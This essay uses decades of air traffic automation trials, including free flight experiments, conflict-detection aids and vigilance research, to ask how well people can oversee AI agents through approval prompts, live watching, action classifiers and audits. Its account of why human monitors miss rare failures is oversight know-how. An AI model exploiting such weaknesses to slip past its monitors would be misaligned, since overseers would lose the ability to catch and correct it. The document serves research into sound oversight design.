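# What air traffic automation trials teach about human oversight of advanced AI

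## Air traffic control and AI oversight: the basic terms

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding and moves them in good order between airports. Human controllers do this work with the help of computers that track each flight, predict its path and warn of problems. Since the 1990s, researchers have also tested having software keep the aircraft apart while a human controller supervises it. Most of these tests used simulators and measured whether the controller noticed when the software went wrong, how long the controller took to step in, and how well they coped afterwards. Companies now ask people to supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer largely by themselves. Evidence on how well this works began to appear in 2025 and 2026.

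### Keeping aircraft apart in one sector

Several controllers manage each flight in turn. Controllers in the airport tower handle take-off and landing, approach controllers handle the climb and descent near the airport, and en route controllers handle the rest of the flight. The automation trials mostly concern en route control.

En route airspace consists of sectors, blocks with fixed sides, a floor and a ceiling. Mediafax's *Câți controlori monitorizează zborurile tuturor avioanelor aflate în orice moment*, a report from Romania's national control centre, describes a typical arrangement. Each sector has two controllers, an executive who talks to the pilots and a planner who arranges how flights enter and leave. When traffic is light, one team can cover the airspace over part of the country from bottom to top. At the busiest times, the centre divides that airspace into as many as five layers,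 each with its own team and radio frequency.

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes the air traffic controller's job as guiding aircraft from their entry points to their exit points while avoiding conflicts among them. In practice, the controller accepts a flight from the neighbouring sector, tells the pilot when to climb, descend or turn, checks that the pilot reads each instruction back correctly, and passes the flight on at the height and place the next sector expects.

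Separation is the minimum distance between aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) gives the en route minimum as 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft need to meet only one of these minimums, so one may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A loss of separation occurs only when both distances fall short at once, and even then a collision is usually not imminent. Two airliners 4 nautical miles apart at the same height have lost separation but may still pass safely.

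A conflict is a predicted loss of separation that someone can still prevent in the short time left. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 miles a minute, so they cover the 5-mile minimum separation in 20 seconds. Controllers therefore look for conflicts many minutes ahead, even though wind, climb rates and pilots' timing make the forecast less certain. Software has to allow for this uncertainty too. The Maastricht centre controls the upper airspace over the Low Countries and north-west Germany. The requirements for one prototype there are 5 miles between aircraft now, 6 miles between their predicted positions one minute ahead, and 8 miles at eight minutes, according to Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*.

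Carvell and colleagues take a simple conflict from the training of British controllers. One aircraft needs to climb and another is in the way. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the second aircraft, or turn the second aircraft behind the first and let the climb continue. Trainees also learn to go beyond the minimum by choosing instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. If the controller then loses the radio or looks elsewhere, the sector stays safe for a while.

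Workload limits how many aircraft one controller can handle. First, every flight requires some work, such as a first call, a clearance or two and a handover, and all of that talk shares one frequency on which only one person can speak at a time. Second, the number of pairs of aircraft that might conflict grows faster than the traffic, from 10 pairs with five aircraft to 45 with ten and 190 with twenty. An experienced controller can quickly rule out most pairs because the two aircraft are at different heights or flying apart, but has to keep checking as flights climb, descend and turn. In the United States, the threshold at which the traffic system flags a high-altitude sector as too full is usually in the teens.

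Splitting a sector helps only up to a point. Each new boundary adds a handover and an agreement between neighbours, so eventually the extra coordination cancels out the work saved. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study by the National Research Council, the advisory arm of the US national academies, ruled out smaller sectors as the answer to growing traffic because many of the most congested regions had already been split this way. It proposed instead letting aircraft fly closer together, with better information about each flight to keep them safe. The economic case for automation is that if the number of aircraft depends on what one controller can keep in mind, handling more traffic requires giving that controller less to keep in mind.

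Three layers protect aircraft from each other, and they come into play in this order:

1. The controller's plan. It works from about twenty minutes down to a few minutes before two aircraft would meet, often with a tool that lists predicted conflicts.
2. The ground-based conflict alert. A computer at the control centre projects the radar tracks forward by about two minutes and flashes a warning on the controller's screen. The controller still has to devise the solution and speak it.
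3. The airborne collision avoidance system. Equipment on board questions the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radios that answer with identity and height, and estimates the time left before the closest approach. With roughly 15 to 35 seconds to go it orders the pilot to climb or descend, and two equipped aircraft coordinate so that their orders do not match.

Pilots must follow the airborne system even when it contradicts the controller. The system works without radar or ground staff, but like the ground alert it depends on working transponders. On some Airbus types the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, so this last layer is already the most automated of the three.

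Automated separation changes the first layer. Software detects the conflict, works out a new route or heading and sends it to the aircraft without a controller approving each one. The controller oversees these plans instead of making them. The ground alert and the airborne system stay in place.

### Four decades of plans to hand over the work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, made the first big attempt. Its 1980s Advanced Automation System was to give control centres new computers and consoles, and later software that would find conflicts, resolve them and eventually issue the instructions. The FAA cut the programme back in 1994 after long delays and steep cost increases, and the part that would have acted for the controller never reached a control room. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998)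 cited the programme as an example of designing to a reliability figure, and warned against this practice because nobody could estimate well how often the software or the human would fail.

By then attention had shifted to free flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and, in its most ambitious form, to make them responsible for staying clear of one another using onboard displays. The council remarked that it may make little difference to the controller whether authority goes to the pilots or to a computer.

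In the 2000s the United States and Europe each began a modernisation programme, NextGen and SESAR, built around precise shared forecasts of every flight's path. The European plan still aims for automated control. Nunez's slides on the version adopted in December 2024 describe a goal for 2045 in which software issues routine clearances to the cockpit by data link, while controllers keep the tasks where people add something. Zou and colleagues note that the first three stages leave people in control and only the last delegates tasks to machines. The current American overhaul followed the midair collision near Washington in January 2025. Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, put its cost at $12.5 billion and reported that the transport secretary was asking for another $30 billion.

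Carvell and colleagues at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, and at two research partners wrote in January 2026 that no system anywhere automates controllers' decisions. They said existing tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do.

The first half of that claim still appears to hold in November 2026, but the second half was already too strong. In March 2024 the Maastricht centre began using a tool called LORD, which shows the controller the whole range of safe and unsafe actions for a given aircraft and lets the controller choose one (TU Delft, 2024). Whether showing every safe heading counts as a suggestion depends partly on how the word is defined, but it does more than flag a conflict.

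Both National Research Council reports use a scale devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which makes the comparison more precise. It runs from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. LORD belongs near level 2, where the computer offers a complete set of options. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at 7 it acts and then informs the human.

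The FAA's newest tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), does a different job. It proposes routes around weather and congestion, which puts it higher on the scale, at about level 4. Its suggestions go first to the FAA's national command centre, which can forward them to local facilities. Both the facilities and the airlines can accept or decline them. SMART covered all 22 US en route centres by 12 November 2026, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that makes SMART said that controllers remain in charge of keeping planes separated and that "the machine never makes a decision". He has an interest in saying so, but the process for handling suggestions supports his claim, and SMART manages traffic flow rather than separation.

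ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype with the growing margins, is the closest candidate for real automated separation. The *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation that runs the centre, describes a future system that would propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out on its own. Carvell and colleagues say that it is not yet in operation.

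Hendrickx sets out two paths to full automation. On the first, software takes over more and more functions everywhere, so a centre inevitably passes through a stage where machines decide and operators monitor them. The designers at Maastricht made the unusual choice of the second path, which skips that stage by fully automating simple traffic early and then widening the range of traffic that counts as simple. They had studied the problem closely and treated having a human monitor a highly automated system as something to avoid, but people who supervise AI agents are often in that position.

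### AI agents and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to carry out multi-step tasks. The model receives a goal in ordinary language and writes a command, for example to open a file or run a test. Software around the model executes the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. A task can take minutes or many hours. The most familiar agents write and change code.

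People oversee agents in three ways. The first is to approve actions beforehand, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. The agent pauses and shows an approval prompt, which asks for permission to delete a folder, for example, or send data to an outside server. Nothing happens without consent, but the work stops each time, and a long task can produce many prompts.

They can also watch while the agent works. The agent acts without asking, and the person follows a running record of its actions and interrupts if something looks wrong. Some developers use an action classifier to do part of the watching. This is a separate AI model that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the person then sees only the cases the classifier passes on to them, control engineers call the arrangement management by exception.

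Or they can audit, reading the logs and the finished work after the agent has stopped. An audit interrupts the work least and allows the most time for thought. It cannot restore a deleted database, but it may lead someone to change the system before the next run.

Approving an AI's actions beforehand, watching them as they happen and auditing them afterwards each have a rough counterpart in air traffic control. A controller who accepts a computer's proposed route is approving beforehand. One who supervises software that keeps aircraft apart is watching, and an investigator who goes through the radar and radio recordings after an incident is auditing.

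*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of human oversight that covers all three: a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed to reduce its risks. The paper judges oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look at behaviour across many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. Approving and watching are forms of real-time oversight, while audits mostly serve systemic and compliance oversight.

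Under their definition, an overseer must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. Without both, a person responsible for oversight has authority only in name. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can produce this situation while looking like human control. The condition is hard to meet because people are poor at watching for rare events. The National Research Council's 1998 report listed this first among controllers' weaknesses.

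Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. The term came out of research on airline cockpits. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

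The Article 14 duty is not yet in force. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover. Ordinary software development is not on the list, so even after both dates, Article 14 will not apply to a company's use of a coding agent to rewrite its own website.

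The law therefore specifies the abilities an overseer must have, but it does not establish whether people can exercise them for hours while overseeing a system that is usually right. Since the 1990s, air traffic control researchers have put trained controllers in that situation and measured what they do. How far do their findings apply to people who oversee AI agents?

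## Theory: why supervising reliable automation is difficult

The explanations that air traffic researchers tested came largely from other industries. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operator's job harder.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as slow and unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together. The tasks are to check that the automatic system works properly and, when it does not, to take over or call someone who can.

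Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions will not work, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than average.

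Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it. A controller who learns of a conflict only from the ground-based alert has about two minutes to understand the situation and act.

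Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor of an automated decision "has been given an impossible task". The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is a weak check if the designers automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough.

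At ordinary traffic levels, an air traffic controller can see that a heading will bring two aircraft within 3 miles of each other without retracing how the software chose it, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But the economic case for automated separation depends on heavier traffic, in which the controller cannot check every pair of aircraft. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

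### Attention, trust and the out-of-the-loop operator

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well people detect rare signals as a watch goes on. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking people to watch for small irregularities in the movement of a clock hand. Bainbridge concluded from his work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The half hour is best read as a rough guide, because Mackworth's observers got worse gradually. Bainbridge thought an automatic alarm would have to do this kind of watching, but asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

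Trust causes a separate problem, complacency, which the National Research Council panel of 1998 described as people checking a system less because it has worked well so far. The vigilance decrement occurs during long, dull watches, whereas complacency is worst when the operator has several other things to do. Giving a bored supervisor extra work could therefore reduce the vigilance decrement but increase complacency. The panel's example was a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed without any obvious sign and slowly took it off course. The crew did not check other sources of position, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket.

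*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) explains these problems together. Operators who are out of the loop struggle to take over because they have lost skill and situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Awareness can suffer because people pay less attention, get different feedback, or process information passively instead of acting on it. Endsley and Kiris found that people made decisions more slowly after an automated adviser failed, and judged passive processing the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

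If they are right, a better screen will not fully solve the problem. With the same display, a controller who had chosen the headings would remember the traffic better than one who had not. The 1998 panel similarly thought that displays of what the automation is doing may be necessary, but that people seem to need to make choices themselves to remember the state of the system. Bainbridge had wondered whether a display could be so easy to read that operators would learn little from it.

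In *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, an article for controllers, NASA researcher Barshi (2024) distinguishes direct control (in the loop) from supervision with a duty to step in (on the loop). Barshi argues that being on the loop is harder, especially when the automation gives no sign of trouble, because the supervisor then does not know when to act. Until designs improve, he recommends thorough training and what he calls "proper paranoia", in which controllers expect reliable machines to misbehave at any minute. That is sensible advice for the start of a shift, but if Bainbridge is right about attention, few people could follow it for hours.

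*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, applies Bainbridge's points on vigilance, takeover and loss of skill to generative AI, and adds a concern about automation bias. It extrapolates from aviation without testing whether the extrapolation holds.

### Four functions, and a limit on automating decisions

Software can take over some parts of a job and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each one a little or a lot.

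For a conflict between two aircraft, gathering means collecting radar tracks and flight plans, and analysing means predicting that the aircraft will come too close. Deciding means choosing which of them turns, and acting means getting the instruction to the pilot. The ground-based conflict alert automates gathering and analysing, and leaves deciding and acting to the controller. The airborne collision avoidance system also automates deciding, and automated separation covers all four functions.

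Designers can use the model to ask how automating each function would affect workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They also consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Two systems that both count as "highly automated" can affect the person in charge very differently. For example, a system that does all the analysis but leaves the decisions to the controller keeps the controller in practice and aware of the traffic.

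The 1998 National Research Council panel, whose report Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit, had already used a similar division to decide how far automation should go. It favoured extensive automation of gathering and presenting information, but recommended high levels of automation for decisions only where uncertainty and risk are fairly low. Where they are greater, it said, the software should do no more than suggest one preferred action, which is level 4 on Sheridan's scale. The panel classed handing an aircraft to the next controller as low-risk because the consequences are easy to predict, and sending a clearance to an aircraft as high-risk because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

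The panel also wanted controllers to carry out suggested actions themselves, by hand or by voice, to encourage them to review each action first. It did not rule out going beyond level 4, but anyone who did so would have to guard against losses of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and provide ways to recover from failure and to resolve the conflict if aircraft lost separation. Automated separation, as defined here, is at level 7 or above, although the panel advised stopping at level 4 for this kind of task.

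Part of the panel's reasoning was that controllers with less skill and awareness need longer to recover from a failure. If automation also lets more aircraft into the sector, they fly closer together and the controller has less time to act. In the panel's view, safety depends on the gap between the time available and the time needed, and both effects can shrink that gap. The panel warned against judging the gap by the median controller's response, since the slowest responses can lead to a very different conclusion. It called its own curve for recovery time plausible but hypothetical, so the limit at level 4 was an expert judgement made before anyone had good data on automated separation.

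### What happens as failures become rarer

Suppose a sector produces one conflict a minute and the software solves 99% of them. The controller then has to catch a failure every 100 minutes on average. At 99.9%, the average gap between failures grows to about 17 hours, and at 99.99% to about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. One conflict a minute is a heavy load, chosen for easy arithmetic. With one every ten minutes, the gaps would be ten times as long.

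| Conflicts the software solves | Average time between failures | Chance of a failure in a given half hour | Eight-hour shifts with no failure | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 minutes | 26% | 1% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 17 hours | 3% | 62% | 59 |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | 0.3% | 95% | 590 |

The most obvious problem is that controllers get less practice. In 167 hours, a controller working by hand would solve 10,000 conflicts, while the same controller supervising software that solves 99.99% of them would solve only the one that the software could not handle.

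Controllers also come to expect fewer failures as software becomes more reliable. With the 99% software, a controller who watches closely for half an hour has about a one in four chance of seeing a failure. With the 99.99% software, the chance is about one in 300, so even a careful controller will almost always find nothing.

Controllers struggle to judge how much to trust reliable software because they learn so little about its reliability from experience. A whole shift without a failure is good evidence that the software is more than 99% reliable, but such a shift is common at both 99.9% and 99.99%. A controller would need about 50 hours without a failure before 99.9% began to look unlikely.

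The rarity of the software's failures also causes trouble for an alarm meant to flag them. The National Research Council report gives figures for a warning system that misses one hazard in 1,000 and sounds falsely in 5.9% of harmless cases. If one case in 1,000 is a real hazard, only about one alarm in 60 is genuine. If this alarm monitored the 99.9% software, it would sound falsely about 59 times in 17 hours and correctly once. Controllers who learn that the alarm is usually wrong may start to ignore it.

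More reliable software is still worth having, even if controllers catch a smaller share of its failures. If a controller catches nine in ten failures of the 99% software, one conflict in 1,000 still gets through. With the 99.9% software, that many get through only if the controller catches nothing. But it is a mistake to assume that the controller will also catch nine in ten of the rarer failures, so that only one conflict in 10,000 gets through. That calculation treats the software and the person as independent, and the panel pointed out that people adjust their vigilance to how reliable they think the automation is.

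Real failures would come in clusters. Software tends to fail on inputs its designers did not anticipate, and a storm or a bad wind forecast can produce many such inputs at once. A controller might see no failures for months and then several in an afternoon.

### Stepping in too early or too late

Management by exception should free the controller from constant monitoring, since the software alerts them only when they need to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), examined what the controller would then have to do. They showed four working controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot a static radar picture of a future airspace where pilots chose their own routes, and gave them the rules that would apply. In the case they describe most fully, two streams of traffic crossed and one aircraft lost its radio just after reporting the start of a climb. Its height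 readings had also failed, so nobody knew its height or where it would go.

The group found fault with each of its options. Taking control of all the incoming traffic would cause a scramble and might space the aircraft further apart than necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controller with messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave those behind free to do something unexpected, and one controller thought it could push aircraft together. A general warning would give pilots little information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. One controller suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays, but even that was doubtful because its transponder might have failed.

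Dekker and Woods drew a general dilemma from this and similar cases. A controller who steps in early does not yet know which aircraft matter, and so has to restrict many of them. That adds work, slows traffic and gives up much of the benefit of delegating, perhaps for a problem that would have resolved itself. A controller who waits learns which aircraft are in trouble, but has less time and takes over while the situation is getting worse.

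They argued that an alarm does not remove the dilemma, because someone still has to decide in advance when it should sound. An alarm that sounds early flags cases that would have come to nothing, and one that sounds late leaves the controller with an emergency. They also distinguished an anomaly, which is a problem in the traffic, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the problem is not handling it well. A computer can measure the distance between two aircraft much more easily than it can tell whether another agent is about to fix the problem.

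Experience may not help much either. After a close call, controllers tend to step in sooner. But when they step in early, they can't tell whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next close call.

In this exploratory study, four controllers talked through difficult cases without time pressure or working software. The cases also gave authority to pilots, not software. Software that manages a whole sector could report its plan, which a silent aircraft cannot do. The study makes a good case that the dilemma exists, but it does not show how often it would arise or how badly controllers would cope with it.

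### Does more automation always mean worse recovery?

These arguments suggest that the more the software does, the better routine operations go and the worse people recover when it fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored one response, which is to keep the operator involved through intermediate levels of automation instead of giving each task entirely to a person or a machine.

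In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but tended to harm situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Stopping automation at that point would be stricter than the 1998 panel's recommendation, which let software suggest a single action.

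Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that such findings carry over to real work. They agree with the researcher Kaber that the field should move away from constrained, artificial tasks, and that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They later found no sign of the trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested recovery from failure.

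The disagreement is about what laboratory tasks leave out. Professional operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues who may notice what they miss, all of which could reduce the effects of a failure. But experiments in realistic simulators usually have few participants and complicated scenarios, so they can easily fail to detect a real effect. Laboratory sessions are also too short to show the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge emphasized, so they could understate the harm as well as exaggerate it. It is reasonable to expect the trade-off in controllers, but only trials with controllers can measure its size.

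### Predictions to test

If the theory is right, trials should show the following:

- People who watch software do the job will notice its failures later, or less often, than people who do the job themselves, and the difference will grow as failures become rarer.
- Better displays will narrow that difference without closing it, because the person still makes no choices.
- Recovery will be worse after the failure of software that chooses and carries out actions than after the failure of software that only gathers and analyses information.
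- Moving the point at which software calls for help will exchange needless interventions for late ones, with no setting that avoids both.
- Controllers who learned to separate traffic by hand will do better in trials than later controllers who did not, so short trials with experienced staff will make supervision look easier than it would be after ten years of automation.

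## Controlled experiments: watching compared with acting

A fairly simple experiment should show whether people who watch notice trouble later than people who do the work. Researchers give the same controllers similar traffic twice, once to control and once to watch, and compare what they notice. The FAA and university psychologists ran experiments like this around 2000, mostly to learn how free flight would affect controllers. The controllers watched pilots rather than software, and the free flight researchers assumed, without testing it, that controllers would watch a program the same way.

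### What controllers lost in free flight

Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, had ten controllers from the FAA's Jacksonville centre work a simulated high-altitude sector under four sets of rules. Under the ordinary rules, aircraft followed fixed airways and pilots needed permission to leave them. Under the second set, aircraft flew straight towards their destinations, but pilots still asked before deviating. In the third, pilots deviated freely and told the controller as they did so. In the fourth, they deviated without telling the controller, who had to notice the turn or climb and ask about it. Under the last two sets, controllers were to overrule pilots only if safety required it.

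Staff who played the pilots followed scripts with 13 to 18 deviations per run, mostly to avoid two storms and a patch of rough air. Each controller worked two scored runs under each set of rules, for 80 runs in all.

To measure what the controllers knew about the traffic, rather than how well they felt they were following it, the researchers froze each run four times at random moments and blanked the radar screen. The controllers marked on an empty map where the aircraft had been. Then they answered questions about those aircraft, such as which sector each would enter next and which ones the weather would affect.

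When pilots could deviate freely, controllers placed fewer aircraft on the map than they did under the ordinary rules, and they knew less about where those aircraft were going next. Supervisors from Jacksonville, who watched over their shoulders, rated their work lower. After the runs, the controllers reported a heavier workload in every version of free flight, which is awkward for anyone who expects monitoring to be restful. (The ratings they gave every five minutes during the runs did not differ reliably.)

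The 80 runs produced 13 losses of separation. Seven came in the 20 runs where pilots deviated without notice, and six in the other 60. That is more than three times as many per run, but the counts are small and come from only ten people. If the rules made no difference, a spread at least this uneven would occur about one time in twelve. Endsley and colleagues called the result worrying and drew no statistical conclusion from it, which seems right.

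The controllers rated their own performance about the same under all four sets of rules, but the supervisors' ratings of them differed between the sets. The controllers' and supervisors' ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), and neither varied with losses of separation.

The controllers' shift to monitoring probably doesn't explain all these results, because some of the problems appeared when the regular routes were removed and controllers still had full authority. In those runs with direct routes, they already did worse at naming an aircraft's next sector and at saying which aircraft the weather would affect, and they reported more work. Endsley and colleagues thought less predictable traffic was the simplest explanation for both the extra work and the poorer awareness, although they suspected that being out of the loop also played a part. If they are right, supervisors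 will find it easier to watch software whose behavior they can anticipate, whatever its level on Sheridan's scale.

The awareness results are also a little less reliable than they look. The statistical tests appear to treat around 300 freezes as separate observations, though they all came from the same ten people. The researchers also compared dozens of measures and found no difference on many of them, including how well controllers knew the altitude, speed and heading of the aircraft they remembered. With that many comparisons, a few will come out positive by chance, so the general pattern is more credible than any single result.

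The controllers also had little time to adapt, only a few hours under each set of rules. Some began asking pilots about their intentions as soon as the aircraft entered the sector. This takes radio time, but it is a sensible way to recover some of what they had lost, and with more practice they might have found better ways.

### The same job, done or only watched

Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, came closer to a clean test, because they changed the controller's role more than the way the aircraft flew. They invented a sector that controllers from any American centre could learn quickly. In 30-minute runs with moderate or heavy traffic, the controllers either worked the traffic as usual or watched it without giving instructions. During the runs, the researchers timed the controllers' answers to questions about the traffic,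 since a controller with a good picture of the sector can answer quickly without having to look.

Controllers who were working the traffic answered questions about as fast in heavy traffic as in moderate traffic. Controllers who were only watching took longer, and heavy traffic slowed them sharply. They also put fewer aircraft labels back in the right place at the end of a run. They found watching easier and believed they were as aware as when they were in control. Eye-tracking cameras recorded the same number and length of glances in both roles, but the order of the glances was more regular when controllers only watched. Willems and Truitt thought half an hour was too short to change well-practised habits of looking.

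In 2001 Metzger and Parasuraman published an experiment on the question that matters most for safety, which is when a controller notices a conflict. In one role the controllers found conflicts and solved them by instructing the pilots. In the other they only clicked a button when they saw one. According to an unofficial online summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, the researchers reused the same traffic for both roles and disguised it by rotating the sector and changing the call signs, so that a hard conflict in one role was equally hard in the other. The sector held about 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. (The paper's abstract counts 18 controllers. The summary counts 14, which fits its percentages better.)

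Controllers missed no more potential conflicts when watching than when in control. In both roles, they missed 15% in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. But they flagged conflicts later when watching, on average 197 seconds ahead compared with 251 seconds when in control. The whole difference came from heavy traffic, where the watchers were nearly two minutes later, enough time for two jets flying head-on to close about 30 miles.

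The 65% miss rate should not worry airline passengers, because the controllers were working in unfamiliar airspace without the usual airways, and each had to handle conflicts that the researchers had planted. The comparison between the roles does apply beyond the experiment, because the planted conflicts were the same in each role.

The effect on workload varied across these experiments: free flight raised it in 1997, watching lowered it in 1999, and the controller's role made no difference in 2001. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. Willems and Truitt's watchers had no other task, while the 1997 controllers were still responsible for separation and had to work out what each pilot was doing. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that in their experiment, solving conflicts used up whatever effort active controllers saved on monitoring. A low workload rating can therefore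 come from a supervisor who is comfortable or one who has stopped following the traffic, and a manager cannot tell which from the rating alone.

The 1999 and 2001 studies agree more closely about heavy traffic, where both found that watching did most of its harm. This is a problem for the economic case for automated separation, which depends on fuller sectors. In moderate traffic, where Metzger and Parasuraman found no delay from watching, there is less reason to automate.

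Controllers also did not notice their own decline, a finding that appeared in the 1997 self-ratings and again in 1999. An organisation that asks its supervisors whether they are keeping up should expect a reassuring answer and give it little weight.

### Aids that are sometimes wrong

Some automation only points out conflicts and keeps the controller actively involved. The theory predicts that this kind does less harm when it fails. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that looked for conflicts in simulated free flight. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and their mental workload fell. A second experiment used an inaccurate aid, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

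One conflict is a narrow base for a general claim, but this conflict matters most because only the controller is looking when the aid fails. An imperfect aid can easily improve average detection while making detection worse in this case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller catches 80% of conflicts by hand, 95% when a correct aid points to them and 50% when the aid is wrong. The controller catches more conflicts on average with the aid if it is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 99% reliability the average gain is large, but in the remaining 1% of cases the controller misses half the conflicts instead of a fifth.

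Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, tested software that proposes solutions to conflicts between aircraft with twelve working controllers. As soon as a controller started to enter an instruction for an aircraft in conflict, the software suggested a solution, which the controller could accept or reject. This is about level 4 on Sheridan's scale, the limit that the 1998 panel recommended.

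The controllers liked the tool and used it to solve potential conflicts quickly. They also kept some independence. The researchers describe a controller who worked to avoid an altitude that the software recommended but that was wrong for the aircraft's direction of flight. But the controllers' workload did not change, which may be a consequence of keeping the person in charge. If controllers still have to understand each conflict before they accept an answer, an aid that suggests answers will not let them handle many more aircraft.

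Designers could also leave the decisions with somebody else and give the person monitoring a better display. Endsley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000), in *Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, tried this with ten controllers from five centres. The pilots kept their own aircraft apart, and the controllers could only warn and advise. To simulate a rare pilot error, every run included one pair of aircraft that would not stay safely apart unless the controller stepped in. In half the runs, a small window listed the altitude, heading or speed that each manoeuvring aircraft was aiming for.

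With the window, controllers knew far better which aircraft were following their advice. Their mental workload rose, probably because the window was one more thing to watch. The controllers monitored in every run, so the experiment cannot show how much a better display would narrow the gap between watching and controlling.

In research on pilots, van den Eijkel et al. (2025) concluded that flying by hand does not necessarily improve the detection of problems that the displays do not indicate. They also stressed the value of back-driven controls, which move in the pilot's hands as the autopilot steers. Doing a task keeps people informed when the task gives them feedback. A controller who turns an aircraft can see whether it turns, while someone who clicks "approve" on a command may see no result until much later.

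### Taking detection away from the controller

In May 2015 a NASA team tested the opposite division of work, in which software found the conflicts and eight retired controllers, with about 25 years of experience on average, solved them. The sector held up to 18 aircraft, or 22 in the heavier runs. To keep the controllers from finding conflicts themselves, the team left the radar screen empty until the software predicted one. The screen then showed every aircraft, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and emptied again once the conflict was gone. In the comparison runs the controllers watched the traffic as usual and pressed a key whenever they found a conflict. The researchers measured the time from detection to the instruction that solved the conflict.

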